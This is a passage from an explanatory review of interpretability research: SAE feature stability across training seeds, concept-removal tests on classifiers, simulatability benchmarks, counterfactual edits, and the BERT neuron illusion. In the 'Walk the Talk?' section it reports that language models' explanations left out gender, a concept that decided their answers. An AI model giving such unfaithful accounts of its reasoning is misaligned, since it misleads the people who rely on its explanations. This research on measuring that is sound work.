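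Sparse probing did better in Chanin's own artificial test. Across 35 SAEs, those with better sparse-probing results tended to match the true directions better. But with 16 features per probe, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on single true features, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So sparse probing can detect a poor SAE, but a high score doesn't show that an SAE is good.

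### Training the same SAE again

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a value called the seed. If the features are really in the language model, a new seed should lead to the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. Because features have no natural order, they matched the features of the two SAEs one-to-one, using an algorithm that maximizes total similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

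Only 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, compared with 42% in a dictionary of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Features with no counterpart had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest available match in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

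In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The researchers call these groups stable and unstable.

The unstable features mostly tracked the surface form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. A typical unstable label was 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while a typical stable one covered the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart with 88% accuracy. Unstable features also mattered less to GPT-2. Removing them did little damage to the SAE's reconstruction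 or to the model's next-word predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many of the labels still scored well for readability, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, but few features were stable when the SAE training was repeated. Stability across training runs could therefore be used to distinguish the random model from a trained one, while the readability scores could not.

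Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a classifier to predict a feature's stability from six statistics of a single run, including how often the feature activates and how similar its direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70M, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 82% for similarity to neighbours alone, the best single predictor, and 61% for activation frequency alone. Features with more similar neighbours were more stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, and somewhat less well on GPT-2 after the researchers rescaled the statistics. Fitting the classifier still requires training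 several SAEs once.

Each of the three studies trained its SAEs on the same texts in the same order, whatever the seed. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal accidents of training but not dataset artefacts. For example, a feature for the "NAME_" placeholders in LMSYS-Chat-1M would probably reappear in every run and count as stable.

### Why the percentages differ

The headline figures range from 30% to 75%, but they answer different questions about different SAEs.

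| Study | Model | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared by two runs |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | A feature reappears in 75% of other runs on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% reappear in both of two other runs |

The share of features that reappear depends heavily on how they are counted. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, 75% of features reappear on average, but only 52% reappear in nearly every run. Lim and colleagues' rule becomes stricter with each extra run, because a feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in any one run has a 64% chance of reappearing in both of two runs and a 41% chance of reappearing in all four.

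Stability also depends on how many features may be active at once. In Lim and colleagues' SAEs, the stable share was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. Most features in the last SAE never activated, and only about 16% of those that did were stable. Stability also varies by layer. In GPT-2, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, while Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect of size varied with the model and layer. SAEs with the older L1 penalty are much more stable than TopK SAEs, but they reconstruct the vectors less well at similar sparsity.

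Studies also differ in how they define a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity of each feature to its closest counterpart, the share of features whose closest counterpart has a similarity above 0.7, and the share that also meets Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule. A feature whose decoder direction has a close match but whose encoder direction doesn't would count toward the second measure but not the third.

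No rule that matches features by direction guarantees that they do the same job. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model and, separately, removed its match from another seed's SAE. The two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. This never happened when the second SAE had random directions. The percentages may not carry over to language models, but features with similar directions could have different effects there too.

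### A warning about names, or another description of the same thing

The unstable features are arguably a warning against naming single features. If the feature for Supreme Court citations exists in one run and not in the next, its name describes the outcome of a training run as much as it describes the model. Paulo and Belrose reach roughly this conclusion. They treat an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the model's vectors and don't claim that the list is complete.

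Gerasimov and colleagues offer another reading, that different runs represent the same structure with different directions. Suppose one SAE has three directions for praise of the cast, the plot and the music: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another SAE might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 0.67. With a matching threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would be counted as having no features in common.

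Their evidence is that unstable features are concentrated in a smaller part of the vector space than stable ones, and that this part is similar from run to run. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features account for another SAE's unstable features almost as well as for its own. In an artificial example, they placed 20 of 100 true directions in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The learned features still covered similar regions in different runs. The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

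Lim and colleagues checked whether stable features might also be an illusion, with any nearby direction in a shared region counting as a match. They found that matched features activated on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest feature had almost no correlation. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns unstable features. It is reasonable to give a stable feature its own name, but an unstable one may only make sense as part of a group.

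If instability is a warning, a researcher counting themes should include only the features that reappear and state how many runs they were tested in. Counting every feature from every run would not give a usable total. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs of about 33,000 features each, roughly 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others, for a total of about 100,000 features found in only one run.

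If the runs describe the same structure in different ways, a count of only the features that reappear is too low, because it leaves out whatever the unstable features represent together. Counting the dimensions of the shared space doesn't work either, because the plane in the artificial example has two dimensions but contains 20 true directions. On this reading, researchers can test whether two runs cover the same space and can name a group of related features, but they can't use the number of features in the dictionary as a count of the themes in the texts.

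## Removing a concept and watching the model

A feature that reappears in every training run may still have no effect on the model's output. To test whether it does, researchers can remove the concept from the model's vectors or change it in the text. The two main studies that test whether a classifier uses its concept clusters, both by Yu and colleagues, remove concepts from the vectors.

### From a prediction to a cluster

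Yu and colleagues call their 2024 method of matching a text's key tokens to clusters LACOAT, for Latent Concept Attribution. One of their examples is a positive film review that BERT labelled correctly. LACOAT explains the label in four steps:

1. Ward's method groups the last-layer vectors of the training reviews into 400 clusters. These vectors include the classification token of every review.
2. A technique called integrated gradients scores the tokens. It starts from an input of zeros, moves to the real input in 500 small steps, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. In the last layer the classification token scores highest, because the classifier computes its answer from that token's vector.
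3. A logistic regression classifier, trained to recognise the clusters, assigns this vector to one of them.
4. ChatGPT describes what the review and the cluster have in common. Here it answered that they praise different aspects of a film and its actors.

In the third step, the classifier often picks the wrong cluster. On held-out vectors from BERT's last layer, its first choice was right 68% of the time, although the right cluster was among its top five choices 94% of the time. Some explanations therefore probably describe a neighbouring cluster.

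Four annotators judged LACOAT's explanations of 50 predictions. The cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, and ChatGPT's description helped in 17.

### The removal test

To test whether a cluster matters to the classifier and not only to a reader, the researchers first average its vectors, which gives a concept vector v. They then take the vector h that the classifier uses for its answer and remove the part that points along v:

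h' = h − (h·v / v·v) v

The product h·v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Suppose a review has the vector h = (3, 1) and the cluster "praise for the cast" has the average v = (2, 1). Then h·v = 7 and v·v = 5, so h' = (3, 1) − 1.4 × (2, 1) = (0.2, −0.4). Suppose also that the classifier's confidence that the review is positive is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the first number in the review's vector. Removing the cluster's direction then lowers the confidence from 0.95 to 0.55. Removing the direction (1, −2), which is at right angles to v, would leave (2.8, 1.4) and lower the confidence only to 0.94.

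LACOAT used a cruder version, which subtracts all of v regardless of how much of it h contains. In the example, this leaves (1, 0) and a confidence of 0.73. As a control, Yu and colleagues also subtracted random vectors of the same length as v. The table shows their results for RoBERTa.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removal | Labels changed by removal | Labels changed by a random vector |
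|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.14% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.55% |

The control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would confuse the classifier. It is a weak control, though, because a random direction barely overlaps with whatever the classifier relies on. RoBERTa's vectors have 768 numbers, so on average only 1/768 of a random direction's squared length lies along any given direction. A cluster average contains everything its members share, which for a cluster of positive reviews includes their positive sentiment.

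In the worked example, removing v deletes 98% of the squared length of h. If accuracy then drops to barely above chance, the reason may be that h no longer encodes whether the review is positive or negative, rather than that praise for the cast mattered. A stricter control would be to remove the average of a different positive cluster, such as "praise for the music". If confidence fell just as far, the effect would not depend on which of the two themes was removed.

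### What a tie between clustering methods means

In their 2026 study of VQLC, the learned codebook, Yu and colleagues used the projection formula to compare three ways of forming clusters. The table gives the results for the four categories of AG News. RoBERTa had been trained on this task, while Llama 2 only received instructions in a prompt.

| Method | RoBERTa: fall in confidence | RoBERTa: labels changed | Llama 2: fall in confidence | Llama 2: labels changed |
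|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 0.726 | 87.5% | 0.028 | 35.4% |
| K-means | 0.718 | 82.7% | 0.010 | 35.0% |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.722 | 82.9% | 0.026 | 35.0% |

The near tie on RoBERTa looks like a ceiling effect. A classifier with no information about a text should give each of four categories a confidence of about 0.25, so if it starts out almost certain, its confidence can fall by about 0.75. With two categories, it can fall by about 0.5. The study contains 18 results for RoBERTa and BERT, from three methods and three datasets, and 17 lie within 0.04 of these limits. The exception is K-means with BERT on AG News, at 0.504. Removal probably erased most of the information that separated the categories, whichever method supplied the vector. If so, the score can't show which method has the better clusters.

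The make-up of the clusters supports the same conclusion. In the LACOAT study, 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters for film reviews were at least 90% positive or at least 90% negative, so the average of almost any cluster would reflect sentiment as well as theme.

Methods can also get similar scores while giving different explanations. For a news text about the slowing US economy, VQLC found a cluster about oil prices and economic data, K-means found one about oil prices and the stock market, and hierarchical clustering found one about jobless claims and factory orders. Removing concepts found by each method lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence on AG News by 0.195, 0.203 and 0.196 respectively. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the methods found the same concepts, or that any one of the three themes is the reason for the prediction.

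### What a small effect means

Llama 2's confidence hardly moved on AG News, yet more than a third of its labels changed. Yu and colleagues do not explain this, but it could happen if the model gives each possible answer a low probability. For example, if "Business" has 0.06 and "World" has 0.05, a shift of 0.02 is enough to reverse their order. Probabilities this close would also make the labels easy to change by accident, so a control using a random direction would have been especially useful. The VQLC study reports none, so we don't know how many of Llama 2's labels a random direction would have changed.

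If removing a concept barely changes the model's confidence and labels, the model may not use the concept, or it may also hold the same information in other directions. In these experiments, those directions would have to be in the same vector, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. When researchers intervene in an earlier layer, the vectors of other tokens can also supply the missing information.

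The VQLC study's comparison with SAEs shows that removing a single feature can be misleading. On AG News, switching off the most active SAE feature in the last layer of a newer Qwen model changed 0.6% of the labels, while switching off the five most active changed 20.9%. Testing only the first feature might have suggested that the model made no use of what the SAE had found. Yu and colleagues suspect that several concepts also share the relevant information when a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, which may explain why LACOAT's removal had so little effect on that task.

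Removing concepts one after another deals with part of this problem. Jourdan and colleagues removed COCKATIEL's concepts in order of importance, which affected the classifier faster than removing them in random order. They also ran an insertion test, starting with no concepts and adding them back in the same order. Over ten sets of 10,000 reviews, the classifier's score rose faster than with a random order, and the reverse order did much worse in both tests.

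COCKATIEL's ranking is therefore informative about the classifier. But every ordering used the same concepts, so the tests don't show that these concepts work better than arbitrary directions. They also don't show whether the concepts' names are right.

### Predicting the classifier from its explanation

Another way to test an explanation, including its concept names, is to see whether it helps a reader predict what the classifier will do. Researchers call this simulatability. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as readers because studies with people are expensive. The reader first gets a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class, each represented by a few words. It then sees example texts with the classifier's answers, sometimes along with the concepts behind each answer. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers to new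 texts without seeing explanations for them, since these could give the answer away.

When GPT-4o-mini was the reader, non-negative matrix factorisation (the technique used in COCKATIEL) ranked first among the concept-finding methods, ahead of SAEs. Two classical techniques that capture as much variation as possible in a few directions ranked below giving no explanation.

This ranking depends largely on tests in which the researchers replaced class names such as "Surgeon" with placeholders such as "Class_0". With the real names, explanations made no clear difference. GPT-4o-mini seems to have classified the texts without using the concepts.

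In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined this shortcut with four other language models as readers. They balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, and a reader that always gave the correct class would score 0.5. On several datasets, readers scored above 0.7 from the class names alone, so they also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly for three of the readers and lowered them for the fourth.

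Even the quality of the concepts made little difference to the score. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE produced words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth" for the class "dentist", while another method produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

Hiding the class names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately empty explanation that only names the predicted class. If the classifier outputs "Class_0", the explanation is "surgeon". This doesn't explain how the classifier works, but it reveals what "Class_0" stands for, and it beat every real method. So a high score with hidden names may only mean that the concepts reveal the class. The removal test has much the same weakness, since a vector that contains only the predicted class would do very well on it.

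The explanations helped most on texts whose labels are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers could not rely on their own judgement. The readers were fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. Stronger models might make better use of the concepts.

### Changing the concept in the text

A researcher can also leave the model's vectors alone, change one concept in the text, and compare the answers. The difficulty is to change only that concept and whatever depends on it. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, solve this by generating the texts themselves. One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants:

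1. A program draws values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience, following rules that the researchers wrote. In these rules, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through other concepts, such as education.
2. GPT-4o writes a statement from these values, a short profile of the applicant and a template.
3. The program changes one value, for example the applicant's gender, and recalculates every value that depends on it.
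4. GPT-4o writes the statement again with the same profile and template.

The effect of a concept is the difference between a model's answers to the two statements, and an explanation should match that effect. The researchers checked how often explanations correctly ranked two changes by their effect. Guessing would be right about half the time.

The best method used a model trained on the same task to look for an existing text that was similar to the original but had the changed value. It got 74% of the comparisons right. The researchers also tested concept erasure, which changes vectors as little as possible so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen attribute from them. They could only apply erasure to their medical dataset, where a concept is a symptom that a patient either has or lacks. Erasure got 46% of the comparisons right on that dataset, and the best method got 75%.

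One likely reason is that erasing a symptom from a vector differs from writing about a patient who doesn't have it. Erasure makes texts with and without headaches look alike on average, which leaves the symptom unknown rather than absent. Other removal tests may have a similar problem, although removing a cluster average is a different operation from erasure. The benchmark covers only concepts that researchers listed in advance, and Toker and colleagues did not use it to test discovered clusters.

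Editing a text can also show that a model's explanation leaves out the concept that decided its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender.

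Matton and colleagues then had GPT-4o list and edit the concepts in 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. For each concept, they compared its effect on the answers with how often the explanations mentioned it. The correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions, it was between 0.30 and 0.50. The samples are too small to rank these models, all of which are now old, but in both sets of questions the explanations left out some concepts that clearly affected the answers. The researchers note that the editing model sometimes makes mistakes and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated.

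### When the model really uses an artefact

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still describe how the dataset was built. Another LIBERTy dataset contains simulated interviews with nurses, used to predict their risk of violence at work. The researchers wrote a strong effect of gender into the rules that generate the data. They measured effects as the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities, which is at most 2. Changing a nurse's gender had an effect of 1.27 on the true outcome, 1.31 and 1.19 on the predictions of two models trained on the data, and 0.74 on those of a third. The effect on the predictions of Llama 3.1, which had not been trained on the data, was only 0.23.

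The explanation "this classifier relies on gender" would be correct for the trained models. They learned the link to gender from rules that Toker and colleagues adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota and do not present as a model of the real world. Removing gender from the vectors or changing it in the text can show that a classifier depends on it, but not whether the link holds outside the dataset.

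Ordinary datasets come without written rules. AG News contains many Reuters articles, and some still include web-page code that once linked to stock quotes. One article in the VQLC study reports a loss at the software company Intuit and includes the name Reuters and a stock symbol. Its AG News category is science and technology, but Qwen2.5-3B labelled it "Business". Hierarchical clustering matched it to a cluster in which four of the five sample texts named Reuters and two contained the leftover code.

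This cluster could represent company results, the format of agency reports, or both, and removing its average would remove them together. A classifier trained on AG News might well learn that stock-quote code signals business news. If so, a large fall in confidence would accurately reflect the classifier's reliance on a formatting artefact. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could do so by deleting the code and the agency's name from the articles while leaving the news unchanged. If the classifier's labels changed, it would be relying on the format.

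## Repeating the analysis on a second dataset

A researcher has to suspect that stock-quote code matters before deleting it from news articles, but running the same model on texts from another source can also expose problems that nobody suspected. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that parts of BERT that had seemed to represent one concept seemed to represent another when the texts changed.

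### Neuron 221

The researchers used the smaller BERT without further training. They represented each sentence by the vector of its classification token in the last layer, and called each of the 768 numbers in this vector a neuron. To learn what a neuron responded to, they sorted the sentences in a corpus by the neuron's value and read the ten with the highest values.

The top sentences for neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. In Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would be an obvious label. In Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

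Each of the three labels fits its own list well. A researcher who had seen only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt the label "song titles", which might even have predicted the neuron's activity on other Quora questions.

### A blind comparison with random sentences

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT.

| Corpus | Texts | Sentences |
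|---|---|---|
| QQP | Questions from Quora | 164,246 |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 |
| Wiki | A random selection from English Wikipedia | 203,736 |
| Books | Online novels | 198,085 |

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three of the sentences shared, including their length or a phrase. Two people judged every set.

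| Sentences shown | Number annotated | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns were far rarer in random sets of sentences, so the top-ranked sentences have something in common. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, and the patterns were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. A recognizable pattern in the top sentences is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that particular neuron or direction for the concept in the label.

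The random sets provide the kind of control that Dalvi and colleagues' annotation study lacked. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, while both did in only four. A single reader is therefore likely to see many patterns that aren't there, although the rate may be different for clusters of words than for sets of sentences.

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after merging patterns that meant the same thing. One set of ten sentences can contain several patterns, so this average isn't exactly a count of changed meanings. It would also help to know how many patterns two samples from the same corpus produce. Sajjad and colleagues checked ConceptX on other splits of their data, but a new split of the same news text can't show whether a result is specific to news, only whether it depends on the sample.

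### Why the pattern changes

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. The first is that sentences from the four corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's vector space, so that a linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. If the vectors had only two numbers, and the first was the neuron of interest, the top Quora questions might lie near (0.9, −0.8) and the top Wikipedia sentences near (0.9, 0.8). Both groups have a value of 0.9 on the neuron but are far apart on the other number, so there is little reason to expect them to be about the same thing. BERT's actual vectors have 767 other numbers on which the groups can differ.

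The datasets' separate regions explain why the pattern changes from one dataset to another, but not why a pattern appears in each. The researchers attribute the pattern to local similarity. Sentences with nearby vectors tend to resemble one another, and the top ten sentences for a direction often come from one small neighbourhood at the edge of a dataset. The reader correctly sees what these sentences have in common but mistakes it for the meaning of the direction.

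They tested this by measuring two sets of similarities: those between the top sentences and their ten nearest neighbours in the corpus, and those among the top sentences themselves. If the top sentences come from one neighbourhood, the two sets should look alike. The locality score compares them:

L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

Here h₁(i) and h₂(i) count how many similarities from each set fall into range i. If the counts across four ranges are 0, 2, 6 and 2 for one set of ten similarities and 2, 6, 2 and 0 for the other, the smaller counts in each range add up to 4 and the larger ones to 16, so the score is 4/16 = 0.25, compared with 1 for identical distributions.

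The average score was 0.026 for directions in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). Within QNLI and Wiki alone, the difference was not statistically significant. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns arise mainly from local similarity. The test supports the view that local similarity contributes, but both averages are so low that it is harder to establish that it is the main cause. A high score also can't distinguish a local cluster from a concept that holds everywhere, because either would make the top sentences similar. But a concept that holds everywhere cannot explain a neuron whose apparent meaning changes between corpora.

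A small number of odd sentences also dominated the lists. Across all 768 neurons, 4,551 different Quora questions filled the 7,680 top-ten places. The 1% of questions with the greatest average distance from the rest took 48% of those places. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, with quotation marks nested inside quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Neuron 221 may therefore appear to respond to songs partly because questions about lyrics have unusual punctuation. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 1% or 10% of questions.

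The remaining cause is that people read too much into the sentences. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. They judged different sets, so the sentences may explain some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the annotators also had different standards.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The study distinguishes three ways in which a model might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that works everywhere, so moving along it from any starting point leads to more and more sentences with the concept. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A local concept forms a cluster and has no direction. If mathematics were a local concept, the neighbours of "e=mc²" would be full of numbers and symbols, but mathematics would not become steadily more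 common along any direction.

A concept cluster is at most evidence of a local concept. Methods that use concept directions assume more, but a direction learned from a single corpus may apply only to that corpus. For instance, the direction for abuse that Nejadgholi and colleagues built from tweets might not detect abuse in letters or novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global directions by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences of a corpus by activation and divided them into five equal groups. In each group, they counted the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus. They matched a neuron with a token if the token became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, through all five groups. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 increased.

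| Corpora in which the pair had to match | Share of neuron-token pairs |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

Five counts can be ordered in 120 ways, and only two of these rise or fall steadily, so 1.7% of pairs would match by chance in one corpus. Fewer than one in ten million would match by chance in all four. This baseline is very easy to beat, because words and neurons are clearly related within each corpus. A stricter baseline uses the observed match rate for each corpus and treats matches in different corpora as independent. Multiplying the four rates gives 0.5%, about a quarter of the observed 1.9%.

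The 1.9% includes some tokens that became more common in one corpus and rarer in another, but most changed the same way in all four. The token became more common in all four corpora in 0.8% of pairs, and rarer in all four in another 0.8%. If the corpora were unrelated, only about 0.06% of pairs would show either pattern. Some directions therefore keep part of their meaning across very different texts.

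Fewer than one in ten of the matches in any single corpus held in all four corpora. The quotation mark matched most often, with 125 neurons, followed by "can", "is", "are" and "was". Only a few of the top twenty tokens, such as "God" and "she", suggest a subject. Many of these global directions may track tense, punctuation or the difference between statements and questions. The test also does not account for the size of the effect, so a slight but consistent change counts as a match.

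Reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find such directions. A sentence usually involves several concepts, and a direction can too. If a direction combined ten global concepts equally, its top ten sentences might include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern.

### Narrower claims and mixed corpora

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. But a different pattern in the second dataset doesn't always refute the original interpretation. Novels contain few questions about the meaning of songs, so such questions were unlikely to reach the top ten there, whatever neuron 221 represents. A fairer test would collect sentences about songs from every corpus and check whether they activate the neuron more than other sentences from the same corpus. If they activated it more only on Quora, "song titles" would be a dataset-level concept.

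One possible reply to the illusion is to use a mixed corpus from the start, so that a label has to fit texts from several sources. But the top of a mixed list can still come from one source. For a given neuron and two of the four corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62%, every one of the top ten in one corpus was higher than all ten in the other, so the top ten of the combined corpora would all have come from the same place. Researchers who use a mixed corpus should therefore take examples from each source separately and include some with weaker activations. (Clustering several corpora together has a related problem, because texts may group by source.)

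Another reply is to restrict the claim to neurons tied to one predicted word. "This neuron makes the model more likely to predict 'John'" is a claim about the neuron's effect, which researchers can check by changing the neuron's value. It can be true even if the texts that activate the neuron don't all share a theme. But many neurons may not be tied to a single word, and researchers can learn little about a model's themes from a claim about one word.

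### Whether neurons have one main job

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap cite the 2021 study as one reason researchers stopped explaining models by their neurons and turned to SAEs and other learned directions. They argue that the case against neurons is weaker than it looked. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar view at about the same time.

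The 2026 work uses "neuron" in a different sense. In each layer of a language model, a small network called an MLP follows the attention step. For every token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, which are the neurons in this work, and adds a combination of them to the token's vector. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect the model to use them as separate units. There is no such clear reason for the individual numbers in BERT's output vector, and in the 2021 study they were no easier to interpret than random directions. The illusion in BERT is therefore compatible with interpretable neurons in an MLP.

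*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B by Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire. They examine each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and call each set a "pole". They estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these numbers depend on what one counts as a single job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

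A neuron's weak activations matter when the dataset changes. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the era. In a corpus that never mentions the Titanic, its top sentences would come from these weaker responses. A reader might then label it "steam engines", and the neuron would seem to have different meanings in the two corpora even though the topics are related. This could explain some illusions, but it's hard to see how it would connect sentences about the meaning of songs with one about a walkie-talkie in a coat.

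*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) adds measurements from a newer Qwen model. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A language model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. Success on newly written texts is good evidence that a description isn't just a summary of the examples it came from. But it tests only whether the neuron responds to what the description names, not whether it also responds to something else. For example, the paper mentions a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which might not be rare in a collection of storm reports.

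Shone and Dunlap study what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. If neurons were sorted by the texts that activate them, this one would seem to be about computer security in one corpus and the Bible in another, even though it has the same effect in both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure covers only concepts added at the same time, so it could leave out neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative.

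How well these results answer the 2021 study depends on which texts they came from. Descriptions can score well on a large corpus overall and still fail on one of its sources, as a label for neuron 221 would fail on novels. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from. The post proposes tests on nonsense text, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A simpler check would repeat the 2021 design by writing each neuron's description from one corpus, then measuring its accuracy separately on questions, encyclopedia articles and novels.

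A model can also sort its texts internally. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as the one Tigges and colleagues studied, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Each expert therefore receives only a selection of tokens, much as an analyst with only Quora questions sees only a selection of English. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how selective the experts' neurons were, meaning how few distinct tokens produced their strongest activations. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons appeared nearly as selective when K-means sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on the model from Goodfire's paper, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, or tested the 90% figure. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for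 models with and without experts, which suggests that routing is not the whole explanation.

Even if most neurons serve one function, an explanation in terms of neurons may be long. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. But inneratom-ai calculated that the smallest Gemma 3 model must keep about 14,000 neurons active per token, and the largest about 286,000, for prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

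### When the probe dataset changes the explanation

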